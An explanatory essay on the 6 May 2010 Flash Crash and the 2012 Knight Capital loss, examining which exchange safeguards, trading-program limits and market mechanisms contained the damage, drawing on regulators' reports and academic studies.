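# What contained the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital trading loss

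## The safeguards US markets had before May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the Knight Capital trading loss of 1 August 2012 were two failures of automated trading in US markets. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, investors were already nervous about Greek debt. The main US share indices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. At 2:47 p.m., the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) by Schapiro, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. The index then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

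The second failure began inside one firm, the broker Knight Capital. Its faulty order router, a program meant to pass customers' orders to the exchanges, sent out a huge number of orders that no customer had placed. Within 45 minutes Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and it lost more than $460 million as a result.

Several things may explain why neither failure grew into a financial crisis. Each program could do only one thing. Exchanges could halt trading, limit prices or cancel trades. People could step in, and firms had capital to absorb a loss. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which safeguards existed at the time and how each worked.

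### How the markets fit together

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock it trades, listing the orders waiting to be filled. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book if nobody meets it. A market order sets no price and trades at once against the best orders waiting. Market depth is the quantity waiting in the book. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gives an example. Buyers on one exchange are waiting for 500 shares at $10.00, 1,500 at $9.99 and 5,000 at $9.97. An order to sell 7,000 shares uses up all of them, and the last shares sell for three cents less than the first. If the 5,000-share buyer had withdrawn a second earlier, a market order of the same size would have sold the remaining shares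 at whatever lower prices other buyers had offered.

Market makers are firms that undertake to quote both a buying and a selling price. Exchanges once required them to keep those quotes reasonably close to the market price, but had dropped the requirement by 2010, arguing that competition made it pointless. A market maker that wanted to stop trading could therefore comply with the rules by posting a stub quote, a placeholder such as an offer to buy at one cent.

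Many investors also leave stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level. On the share exchanges, an active stop order to sell commonly became a market order, which was filled at the best available price, however low. This limits the investor's loss in a calm market, but in a fast fall one stop order can push the price down to the level that activates the next, so the selling continues without anyone making a new decision.

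Trouble can also spread from one market to another. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, the main index of 500 large US companies. Buyer and seller agree a price now and settle the difference in cash later, at $50 for each index point. With the index at 1,100, one contract covers about $55,000 of shares. Traders exchanged some 2.1 million contracts a day in April 2010, all on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The exchange-traded fund SPY tracks the same index but trades like a share. Arbitrage traders watch all these prices, and if the E-Mini falls before the shares do, they sell the shares and expect the gap to close. Heavy selling in Chicago therefore pushes down share prices in New York almost at once. Exchange-traded funds are also linked to the shares they hold because certain large dealers can swap blocks of fund shares, often 50,000 at a time, for the underlying shares,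 or the reverse.

Shares traded in many places. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1 percent of the trading in its own listed shares in 2005 and only 25.1 percent in 2009. Rival exchanges, private trading systems and brokers who filled orders in-house handled the rest. An SEC rule barred any of these venues from trading at a worse price than another exchange was displaying, but only if a computer could reach the better price immediately. Brokers' routers split a customer's large "parent" order into small "child" orders and spread these over the exchanges.

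By this time much of the market's depth came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and often, holding small positions for short times. One such firm could make over a million trades a day, and the group was often estimated to account for half or more of all US share volume. Many had no duty to keep quoting when prices fell. They were also not suited to absorbing a large sale. According to *The Flash Crash*, a slide presentation built on audit records of E-Mini trading, they kept small inventories on 6 May, as on the three days before, and took more orders out of the book than they put in. Caution also had a drawback, since every check in a trading program's code slows it down, as the CFTC and SEC staff noted.

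### Halts and pauses

Safeguards against a trading failure work in four ways: they stop activity, limit prices, reverse trades or absorb losses. The best-known safeguard that stops activity is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all US share trading when a main index falls by a set percentage. It was a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost almost 23 percent. The next day, selling forced so many improvised halts that the markets nearly shut down completely. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In October 1988 the exchanges adopted a one-hour halt for a 250-point fall in the Dow and a two-hour halt for a 400-point fall, roughly 12 and 20 percent at the time.

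Before 2010 these breakers had halted trading on just one day, 27 October 1997. The triggers then stood at 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that the points no longer meant a crash. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell rapidly, and by 3:30 the second trigger had closed the market for the day with the Dow down about 7 percent. Regulators and exchanges agreed afterwards that such a fall had not justified an early close. In April 1998 they switched to percentages, and these levels still applied on 6 May 2010:

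| Fall in the Dow from the previous close | Time of day | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | before 2:00 p.m. | one hour |
| 10 percent | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| 10 percent | 2:30 p.m. or later | none |
| 20 percent | before 1:00 p.m. | two hours |
| 20 percent | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | one hour |
| 20 percent | 2:00 p.m. or later | rest of the day |
| 30 percent | any time | rest of the day |

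Regulators deliberately left the 10 percent circuit breaker off late in the afternoon because they wanted the market to reach a normal close. This mattered on 6 May because the steep part of the fall came after 2:30. Only the 20 percent trigger was in effect at that hour, as the CME's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Even a 15 percent fall would not have halted trading, so the Dow's largest drop of the day, 9.16 percent, was not close to triggering the breaker, as people sometimes assume it was.

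The CME in Chicago had a much quicker safeguard called Stop Logic, a function of its electronic trading system that deals with the chain reaction of stop orders. The system calculates how far the waiting stop orders would move the price if they all traded. If they would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, it stops matching orders for five seconds during the day or ten seconds at night. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, so buyers have a chance to arrive before the next trade. The CME developed Stop Logic for thinly traded contracts at night, but it had also paused the E-Mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. On 6 May it paused the E-Mini at 2:45:28 p.m. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Eric Noll of the exchange company NASDAQ pointed out that the CME had nearly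 the whole market in these futures, so its pause was in effect a market-wide halt.

The New York Stock Exchange's pauses in individual shares had a much narrower reach. The exchange set a slow-trading band, officially a "liquidity replenishment point", around the latest price of each share. For a share at $20, the band might extend 40 cents either way. The exchange reset the band every 30 seconds, and a price move of 1 to 3 percent in that time would generally reach its edge. Automatic trading in the share then stopped, and the exchange held an auction in which the share's assigned market maker looked for more buyers or sellers. This often took a fraction of a second but could take a minute or more on a bad day. Larry Leibowitz, the exchange's chief operating officer, told the same U.S. Senate hearing that the bands were triggered a few hundred times on a typical day.

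While New York was in this slow mode, however, computers could not trade against its quotes immediately, so the quotes lost their protection. New York could slow only its own trading, and other exchanges could go on trading the same share at lower prices. The CFTC and SEC staff recorded two opinions about the result. One was that orders moved from New York to exchanges with fewer buyers and drove prices lower there. The other was that the auctions brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Both can be true of different shares, or of the same share a few seconds apart.

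Trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. Schapiro explained that programmers typically develop a trading program from past market data and may set it to shut down when events no longer fit the patterns it exploits. A shutdown can protect the firm, since strange prices may mean bad data or a broken model, but it removes waiting orders just when sellers need them and can deepen the market's fall. Staff could also switch a program off by hand if they noticed in time.

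### Price bounds, cancelled trades and capital

The CME's system refused any E-Mini order priced more than 12 points, about 1 percent, away from the last trade. Because this band moved with the market, it caught typing errors but did not prevent a steady decline. The system also refused any single order for more than 2,000 contracts, worth about $110 million. The average trade was for six contracts. A program that sold a huge quantity in small orders would pass both checks. Unless the trader chose otherwise, an E-Mini stop order could sell no more than three points below the price that activated it.

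Until January 2008, the CME's rules also included a 5 percent limit on the daily fall in index futures. This limit held for ten minutes, followed by a short halt and then a lower limit. The CME abolished the 5 percent limit to bring its rules into line with those of other exchanges, leaving limits at 10, 20 and 30 percent. Share indices fell far enough on 6 May that the old limit would very probably have taken effect.

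Shares had no price limits, though some exchanges put a collar on market orders. NASDAQ, for instance, cancelled any part of a market order that would have traded more than 25 cents or 5 percent, whichever was greater, beyond the best price available when the order arrived. But a seller could avoid the collar by sending a limit order with a very low limit, and Noll told the U.S. Senate that few market orders came in on 6 May. The limit-up-limit-down rule, which now forbids trades outside a moving price band, came into force in April 2013, after both events.

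If a bad trade got through, the exchanges could cancel it. Under rules they had revised in late 2009, officials could consider a trade "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from the last one reported across all markets. The threshold was 10 percent for shares under $25, 5 percent for shares between $25 and $50, and 3 percent for shares above $50. When errors hit several exchanges at once, officials could agree on a wider threshold, but no rule specified what it should be. A trader who bought in the middle of a collapse therefore could not know whether the purchase would stand. Schapiro acknowledged that this was unfair to those who step in to buy, because they take a real risk and cancellation removes their reward. Cancellation also weakens firms' reason to prevent errors, so NASDAQ preferred to let a mistaken trade stand if its price was near the market.

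The CME normally let any E-Mini trade within six points of the market price stand. Stop Logic also paused trading at a six-point move. The pause was meant to come before prices reached the range where trades might be cancelled.

The remaining safeguards provide for losses without affecting the trades themselves. A share trade in 2010 took three business days to settle, and either side might fail in that time. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and bears this risk. The National Securities Clearing Corporation does this for shares. In futures, the CME's clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. At least once per trading session, it collects cash from member firms whose positions have lost money and pays it to those whose positions have gained. Each member is responsible for its customers' trades. If a member cannot pay and its collateral falls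 short, the clearing house may have to draw on money from the other members. This is one way losses can spread to sound firms, which is known as contagion.

A broker's own capital is the first to absorb its losses. The SEC's net capital rule requires a broker's liquid assets to exceed its debts by a set margin, and the broker must count the shares it owns at less than their market value. A broker that suddenly acquires billions of dollars of shares can therefore fall below the requirement before their prices move.

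The two markets also differed in their automatic checks to prevent losses. Since 2008 the CME's system had let firms set a credit limit for each customer who sent orders directly, and in April 2010 the exchange required its members to use this feature. For shares, the SEC had only proposed, in January 2010, to require every broker to have such checks.

### Narrowness

Exchanges, regulators and firms put all of these safeguards around trading programs, whereas narrowness is a property of the program itself. A narrow program does one task in one setting and cannot pursue its goal by other means. If the exchange stops matching orders, a selling program waits, tries again or gives up, depending on its code. It cannot open an account with another broker, borrow money or call the exchange to object. A router that tries a second exchange when the first is slow is still narrow, because its programmers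 wrote that option into the code beforehand.

A narrow program can be very complicated. High-frequency trading programs are, though they only trade. Simplicity can also make matters worse. One lesson of the regulators' final report, which the blog Misunderstood Finance reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements, especially when the program doesn't factor in price. A program could use price, volume and time of day and be just as narrow as one that uses volume alone.

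Schapiro observed, however, that automated systems follow their code whatever the outcome, whereas a person would probably have stopped orders from trading at absurd prices such as a penny a share. The inflexibility that prevents a program from getting around a halt also prevents it from reacting to an obviously absurd result that its programmers did not foresee.

Limits that other people impose on a program are different from the program's own narrowness. When the CME rejects an order for 3,000 contracts, it does so because of the exchange's cap, which would also block the same order from a brilliant human trader. To show that narrowness contained a failure, one has to argue that a more flexible program with the same goal would have got around the barriers and done more damage. That is harder to support than the observation that the program was narrow and the damage was limited.

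### A test for each safeguard

Four questions help to separate what contained the damage from what merely happened to be there:

- Did the safeguard exist on the day?
- Did it act?
- Did the damage stop when it acted?
- What would probably have happened without it?

The circuit breakers of October 1997 show why the third question is necessary. They halted trading, but prices kept falling as soon as it resumed. Even when a fall ends at a halt, the halt may not be the reason, because prices that have dropped far enough attract buyers anyway.

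Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, used NASDAQ order book data to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after May 2010. Their method was difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time when only one of them is subject to the event under study. Pauses tended to break short price trends and helped traders find a sensible price, but they did not calm the market. The rule also made traders behave differently in anticipation of a pause, so a safeguard can have an effect even on a day when it isn't triggered.

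Trading records can show whether a halt occurred, and to the second when it did, but they don't record what a program was unable to try. The case for narrowness therefore has to rest only on the fourth question and on a judgement about what a more capable program would have done in the same minutes.

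## 6 May 2010, 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.: how automated selling drove prices down

### The sell program

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started an automated order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed of Overland Park, Kansas. It wanted to hedge its $75 billion portfolio, so that if share prices kept falling, a gain on the futures would offset part of the loss on the shares. The final report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on 30 September 2010, centers its account of the crash on this order.

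The sell program's only rule was to try to sell, each minute, 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. The rule set no minimum price or duration.

Tying a sell order to volume can make sense because heavy trading usually means many buyers, so a seller who takes a constant share of it sells most when the market can best absorb the sale. The rule would also have kept the program slow on an ordinary afternoon. On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 62,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes after 2:32. At that rate, a program taking 9 percent of volume would have needed about three hours to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it finished in about 20 minutes.

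The same company had sold that many contracts in one day before. The staffs found that its traders had entered part of that earlier order by hand and given the rest to several programs that used price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

People disagree about how unusual the 6 May order was. The staffs noted that it produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-Mini position since the start of the year. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, in Nautilus, calls it "large but basically unremarkable" because the seller had made similar trades for decades. The earlier five-hour sale suggests that the speed of the selling mattered more than its size.

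When the CME's Stop Logic paused trading at 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-Mini was 5.1 percent below its price at 2:32. Most of that fall came after 2:41. The price dropped about 3 percent in the next four minutes, then fell faster in the 28 seconds before the pause.

### How volume fed back into the selling

A rule based on volume works badly when the same contracts keep changing hands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute. The program sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts, in the next minute. High-frequency traders buy them but don't want to keep them, so they resell them to one another until each contract has changed hands 11 times. Together with another 10,000 contracts of ordinary trading, this brings the minute's volume to nearly 20,000. In the third minute the program sells about 1,800 contracts, twice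 as many as before, although no new buyers who want to keep them have arrived. If the reselling continues at the same rate, that minute's volume reaches about 30,000 and the program's next target is about 2,700.

The outcome depends on how often each contract changes hands. Call the ordinary volume per minute O, and let each contract from the program change hands k times. The volume V in minute t is then:

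V(t) = O + k × 0.09 × V(t − 1)

With k at 2, volume levels off at about 12,200 contracts a minute and the program's sales at about 1,100, so the feedback has little effect. Once k exceeds about 11, k × 0.09 is greater than 1, and volume and selling keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell or something interrupts the process.

While prices were falling, traders exchanged about 436,000 more contracts than in the same minutes on the days before, or about 12 for each contract the program sold. In the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues put the ratio at 14 for the whole episode, including the rebound. Other investors were also selling heavily, so although these ratios look high enough for a spiral, they don't show how much of the extra trading started with the program.

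### Who bought and who sold

Kirilenko and Kyle's team worked with audit records that identify the account on each side of every E-Mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers ended the day with a large position in one direction, as a pension fund or mutual fund might. High-frequency traders were the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day and held little. Another 179 accounts did the same at a slower pace, and are called slower intermediaries here. Small traders were accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts in the day. All the rest were "opportunistic", a mixed group that included arbitrage traders. The slides for *The Flash Crash* give the number of contracts each group traded between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28:

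| Group | Accounts | Bought | Sold | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 153,804 | 152,436 | +1,368 |
| Slower intermediaries | 179 | 33,694 | 32,489 | +1,205 |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 947 | 1,032 | −85 |

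The 16 high-frequency accounts did about 31 percent of all the trading but ended up with only 1,368 more contracts than they had at the start. Fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts, net, than fundamental buyers bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the sell program had sold by then. Opportunistic traders bought most of these extra contracts, at much lower prices. The market would not necessarily have balanced without the program, since some of the buyers came only because the price had fallen.

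The high-frequency traders could not have held the contracts being sold without abandoning their usual practice, because together they rarely held a net position of more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts, worth around $200 million. *The Flash Crash*, the 2017 version by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also counts the slower intermediaries and finds that the two groups' combined position never passed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days from 3 to 6 May. The sell program alone was more than 12 times that size.

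In the first ten minutes of the fall, the high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts, which cushioned the price. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, competing with the sell program for the same few buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the market's volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The staffs called this "hot potato" trading, because the firms were passing contracts to one another without reducing the group's total holdings.

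None of this required the high-frequency firms to panic or switch strategy. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these firms' holdings moved with the price, and tested whether the pattern changed during the fall. Only one of the many terms they tested differed significantly from the days before. In the earlier 2014 version of their paper, they estimated that the firms shed about half a percent of their holdings each second, both on 6 May and on the three days before. At that rate, a position would halve in about 140 seconds. The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour, and the time they took to halve a position fell from about 175 seconds to 90.

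Ordinary high-frequency trading can still speed up a fall. The 2014 version gives an example in which buy orders for only 100 contracts are left at the best price, 1,000.00. High-frequency traders sell 100 contracts to those buyers, then immediately offer to buy at 999.75 and to sell at 1,000.00. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point lower and earn $1,250 between them. If it stops, they can usually get out without a loss. In a calm market, this moves the price a few milliseconds earlier than it would have moved anyway. In a steep fall, it uses up the last buy orders at one price after another and makes it riskier for slower market makers to leave orders waiting, so they may withdraw.

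High-frequency traders made a disproportionate share of aggressive sales (those that trade at once against a waiting order) just before prices fell, both on 6 May and on the three days before. On 3 to 5 May, they made 34 percent of all aggressive sales, but 55 percent of those among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a level. On 6 May the shares were lower, at 26 and 39 percent, and opportunistic traders had taken over much of the selling just before each drop. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They could not measure how much worse, because the CFTC had closed outside researchers' access to the data after their first results came out. Other researchers are unlikely to be able to check their work for the same reason.

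By 2:45:28, buy orders in the whole E-Mini order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's buy-side depth. At its average pace during the price decline, the sell program alone would have used up those orders in about 24 seconds.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrage spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York. Suppose the E-Mini drops to 1,095 while SPY, which trades at about a tenth of the index, is still at $110. A trader can buy one E-Mini contract and sell 500 SPY shares, with each side worth about $55,000. Leaving aside interest and dividends, the trader earns the five-point gap, worth $250, when the two prices meet, at whatever level. Other buyers then have one fewer contract to absorb in Chicago and 500 more SPY shares to absorb in New York. Some arbitrage traders instead sold the individual shares in the index, which pushed down the prices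 of those shares directly.

This happened too fast for anyone to intervene. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared every E-Mini price change with NASDAQ's order book for SPY. The waiting SPY orders began to shift seven or eight milliseconds after the E-Mini price moved in Chicago, and continued to do so until the E-Mini halt. In the four minutes to the end of 2:44, SPY also fell about 3 percent.

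Arbitrage therefore spread the fall to shares, but it also eased the selling pressure in the E-Mini, where the fall began. The opportunistic traders' net purchases were about 12 times those of the high-frequency traders and slower intermediaries combined, and many of them could probably buy so much only because they were selling shares at the same time. If the two markets had not been linked, shares would have been protected for a while, and the E-Mini would very likely have fallen further.

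### The dispute over causes

The staffs attributed the crash to a combination of a nervous market with little depth, a very large sale that ignored price, and high-frequency traders who traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. If they were right, the obvious safeguard would have been a price limit in the sell program, which the company could have set itself.

In an October 2010 blog post, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma called the supposed feedback between volume and selling "pure speculation" and wanted to see it demonstrated in a simulation. Varma also pointed out that the trouble seemed to begin after the program had sold only about 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million, and argued that somebody had surely sold a few thousand contracts quickly before without causing a crash.

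The research on holdings shows that a sale of 3,300 contracts, though small for the E-Mini market as a whole, was about as much as the high-frequency traders were prepared to hold. It doesn't explain why longer-term buyers were so slow to appear that afternoon.

Aldrich and colleagues later built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and one agent that represents everybody else. When the price drops two steps in a row, a high-frequency trader sells to all the buyers at the best price and then quotes one step lower. They ran the simulation 100 times for each setting and counted a run as a crash if the price moved 5 percent within a minute. When the agent representing everybody else had 80 percent of the turns, no runs crashed. At 50 percent, 53 runs crashed, and at 10 percent, 80 did. Adding selling pressure modelled on the sell program raised these numbers to 2, 68 and 92.

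Aldrich and colleagues take this as support for the staffs' account, and it does support the general claim that a large seller does more harm when few people other than high-frequency traders are present. But the model's high-frequency traders follow a rule that nearly guarantees hot-potato trading, and its seller doesn't speed up when volume rises. The particular feedback that Varma doubted remains arithmetically plausible but has not been tested directly.

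The Chicago exchange defended its market and its customer in a statement on the staffs' report (CME Group, 2010). It pointed out that the company had sold in small orders that adapted to the market's volume, and that other traders could not see the total it planned to sell. The program accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again.

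The 5 percent figure weakens the staffs' account less than it appears to. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would drop below 9 percent when trading accelerated. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, for example, its share would be only 4.5 percent. The total behind the 5 percent figure also includes contracts that high-frequency traders were reselling to each other. Among fundamental sellers, who wanted to reduce their exposure, the program made about 37 percent of gross sales over the whole decline.

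The exchange's other figure, which is harder to dismiss, is that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 and a half minutes while the price fell, and then about 40,000 in six or seven minutes while it rose. If heavy selling by this program were enough to cause a crash, the second period should have been worse. The fall ended because more buyers entered the market, not because the selling stopped.

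CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, had an interest in what was blamed for the crash. After a new suspect appeared in 2015, CME Group (2015) maintained that it and the regulators had both concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with the account by the regulators' staffs, which begins with a sale of futures.

Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market data company Nanex, blamed a different trade. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he believed that one trader bought 3,000 contracts from the original sell program and resold them within 50 milliseconds, which broke through all ten visible levels of buying orders. Prices of shares and funds then had to adjust at once, and the burst of data overwhelmed the systems that processed it. If this is right, the dangerous program was a fast reseller's, and a price limit in the original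 sell program might not have helped much. The CME's cap of 2,000 contracts per order wouldn't have prevented the resale either, because the trader could have split the contracts into two orders.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down and left the large seller dependent on buyers in Chicago alone. According to Aldrich and colleagues, they date the breakdown to about 2:44:27. By then the E-Mini had been falling steeply for two or three minutes, so the breakdown can't have started the fall, though it may help explain why the last minute was so violent.

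Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the breakdown occurred because arbitrage traders reached their position limits, which they agree with the firms that clear their trades. When prices fall without pause, these traders keep buying E-Mini contracts and selling SPY. The two sides offset each other, but the position on each exchange grows until it reaches the limit. A trader may then be unable to take an obvious profit. This is a conjecture, since no one has published the firms' limits. If it is correct, the limits that protected each arbitrage firm and its clearing firm also cut the E-Mini off from buyers elsewhere.

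After the link between the E-Mini and SPY broke, the price gap grew until, at the worst point, anyone could buy the E-Mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, as Yueshen explained in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. The seller sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They regard the company as a victim of the crash, though it could also have been a cause.

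In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Mini futures from London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them, so that other traders see more supply or demand than exists. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four price levels some way above the market, 2,400 in all. The CFTC argued that these orders contributed to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not establish how his trading affected prices on 6 May.

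Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim with the full E-Mini order book for 34 days. The imbalance between selling and buying orders was unusually large in the half hour before the crash, but only at the deeper price levels, where Sarao's orders were. But several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash. When they compared imbalances with price changes over the next five seconds, they found that an extra 2,400 contracts at those levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-Mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only when they included 6 May in the data.

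A regression over mostly ordinary days may understate what such orders do in a market already close to breaking. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out programs that watched the deeper levels of the order book and withdrew because of the orders there. That possibility is worrying, because if one trader's unfilled orders could bring down the whole market, almost anything could have. Preventing the trigger would then be hopeless, and only safeguards that work whatever the trigger would be of much use.

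Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the public price feed. From 2:42:45 p.m., the feed mixed old, unlabelled prices from off-exchange SPY trades with current ones. The highest and lowest reported SPY prices were more than 50 cents apart in 878 quarter-seconds on 6 May, all after the fault began, and in no more than one on any other day in their sample. Traders who saw two prices for SPY may reasonably have stopped trading. But the steep fall began before the fault did, and the staffs had found that most of the trading firms they interviewed used the exchanges' own feeds. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the stale prices were a cause or a symptom.

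### Whether narrowness contained the fall

The sell program sold only one product, on one exchange, according to one number. The high-frequency traders' programs were also narrow in scope, and they kept their positions small. These limits reduced the damage in some ways.

The sell program could sell no more than 75,000 contracts, however far prices fell. This limit did not stop the fall, because the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when prices began to recover. By the time it finished, most of the recovery had already happened.

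The high-frequency traders' small positions had a greater effect. They protected the firms, and according to the slides, these traders as a group were never at a loss that day. A firm that had bought 50,000 contracts on the way down might have been ruined if the price had stayed there, leaving its clearing firm to cover the loss. But keeping positions small also forced the firms to pass the contracts on, which raised the volume. The sell program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster and the price fell faster. It is also unclear whether this was narrowness in the strict sense, because the code is secret and nobody outside the firms knows which limits people had imposed on the programs and which were simply a profitable way to trade.

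The program's other restrictions made things worse. It ignored price, so it kept selling when almost no buyers were left. Because it could sell only E-Mini contracts, it continued in Chicago even when buyers were paying over 1 percent more for the same index in New York. A more flexible seller would have moved some of the order to SPY. That would have put more downward pressure on share prices, but it would also have helped narrow the price gap between the two markets, which the arbitrage traders had stopped doing, and it might have saved the company a good part of its estimated loss.

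The company had earlier sold the same number of contracts using people and more flexible programs. That sale took over five hours and caused no comparable crash. It is the nearest thing to a test of a more capable program with the same goal, and it suggests that such a program would have done less harm on 6 May. But it is only one comparison, and the market may well have been calmer on the day of the earlier sale. A hedger wants a decent price, so a program that was better at hedging would probably have sold more slowly.

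The company wanted to hedge part of a portfolio, which required only a certain number of contracts, so a more capable program with the same goal would not have needed to sell more. A more capable program could have done more damage if it had been given a different goal. If instructed to sell everything within minutes at any price, it could have turned to SPY, options and individual shares as soon as the E-Mini ran short of buyers. If designed to profit from the fall, it could have sold far more than 75,000 contracts and deliberately triggered other people's stop orders.

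## The five-second halt and the recovery, 2:45 to 3:08 p.m.

### How stop orders set off the pause

At 2:45:27 p.m. the E-Mini stood just under 1070. Over the next half second or so, several traders sold about 1,100 contracts and the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent. CME Group reconstructed the sequence in its testimony to the U.S. Senate:

| What sold | Price afterwards | Fall from 1062 |
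|---|---|---|
| Orders from several traders | 1062.00 | none |
| A stop order for 150 contracts, set at 1062 | 1060.25 | 1.75 points |
| Further stop orders that this fall activated | 1059.00 | 3 points |
| Another 150-contract stop order, set at 1059 | 1056.00 | 6 points |

At 2:45:28 the system stopped matching orders because trades at 1056 would have activated more stop orders and moved the price beyond the six points that Stop Logic allows. Trading resumed five seconds later at 1056.75, and the price reached 1097 within three minutes. By 3:00 it was about 1113, roughly two thirds of the way back from the low to the hour's high of 1143.75. Kirilenko and colleagues put the end of the recovery at 3:08.

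Stop Logic reacts only to the part of a fall that stop orders cause. Neither the first 6.75 points of that half-second drop nor the roughly 4 percent the E-Mini had already lost since 2:32 counted towards the limit. The two 150-contract stop orders in the table were worth about $16 million together, compared with $4.1 billion for the sell program. If fewer traders had left stop orders with the exchange, the E-Mini might have fallen just as far without a pause.

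The exchange's three-point limit on each stop order also took effect, since the last order in the table sold down to exactly that level. The next stop order would have had its own three-point limit, starting from a lower price, so the rule could slow the chain reaction but not end it.

### Whether the pause turned the market

Duffy, the CME's executive chairman, told senators that the halt "clearly worked" and that the company had offered its patented halt function to other markets. In October 2010, CME Group urged regulators to require a similar function in all markets.

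The state of the order book supports this view. When matching stopped, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the whole book, and traders had just sold about 1,100 contracts in half a second. Another burst of that size would have used up every buy order then waiting. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, had briefly widened to 6.5 points. At the pace of that half second, prices would have fallen a further 127 points, or 12 percent, in five more seconds of trading. Buyers were still sending new orders, so nothing suggests that the fall would have continued at that pace, but prices could still have fallen a long way in the five seconds the pause lasted.

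The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure in the E-Mini eased somewhat and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. Trading reopened slightly above the last price before the pause, which fits that finding.

How much a five-second pause matters depends on who is trading. MacKenzie points out in *The Five-Second Pause* that the stock market looks quite different on different timescales. Traders can usually give a plausible account of how news moved prices over a day, but researchers looking at thousandths of a second have found odd rhythms and spasms of activity. Orders for SPY normally responded to the E-Mini within about eight milliseconds, and a program working at that speed could have reassessed the market more than 600 times during the pause.

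Richard Ketchum, head of the brokerage industry's own regulator, told the U.S. Senate that computers are designed to withdraw when they don't understand something. He said they need enough time to establish that "the world actually hasn't ended". A person can barely read a price, decide to buy and enter an order in five seconds, so the orders that refilled the order book must have come mostly from programs, or from people who had already decided to buy.

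That last possibility is a problem for the CME's account. The E-Mini had lost 5 percent in 13 minutes without news to justify a drop that large, so investors who thought the index was worth more had a growing reason to buy. Fundamental buyers and opportunistic traders together had already added about 81,000 contracts to their holdings before the pause. Perhaps the price had simply fallen far enough to persuade the remaining investors to buy.

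The pause came exactly at the day's low, but this is weaker evidence that it caused the recovery than it seems. Stop Logic pauses trading when the price moves sharply, so if a fall is going to reverse, the pause will often come near the bottom. A pause also doesn't guarantee a reversal. The pauses of autumn 2008 came in market conditions that the CFTC and SEC staff considered similar, and share prices kept falling until March 2009.

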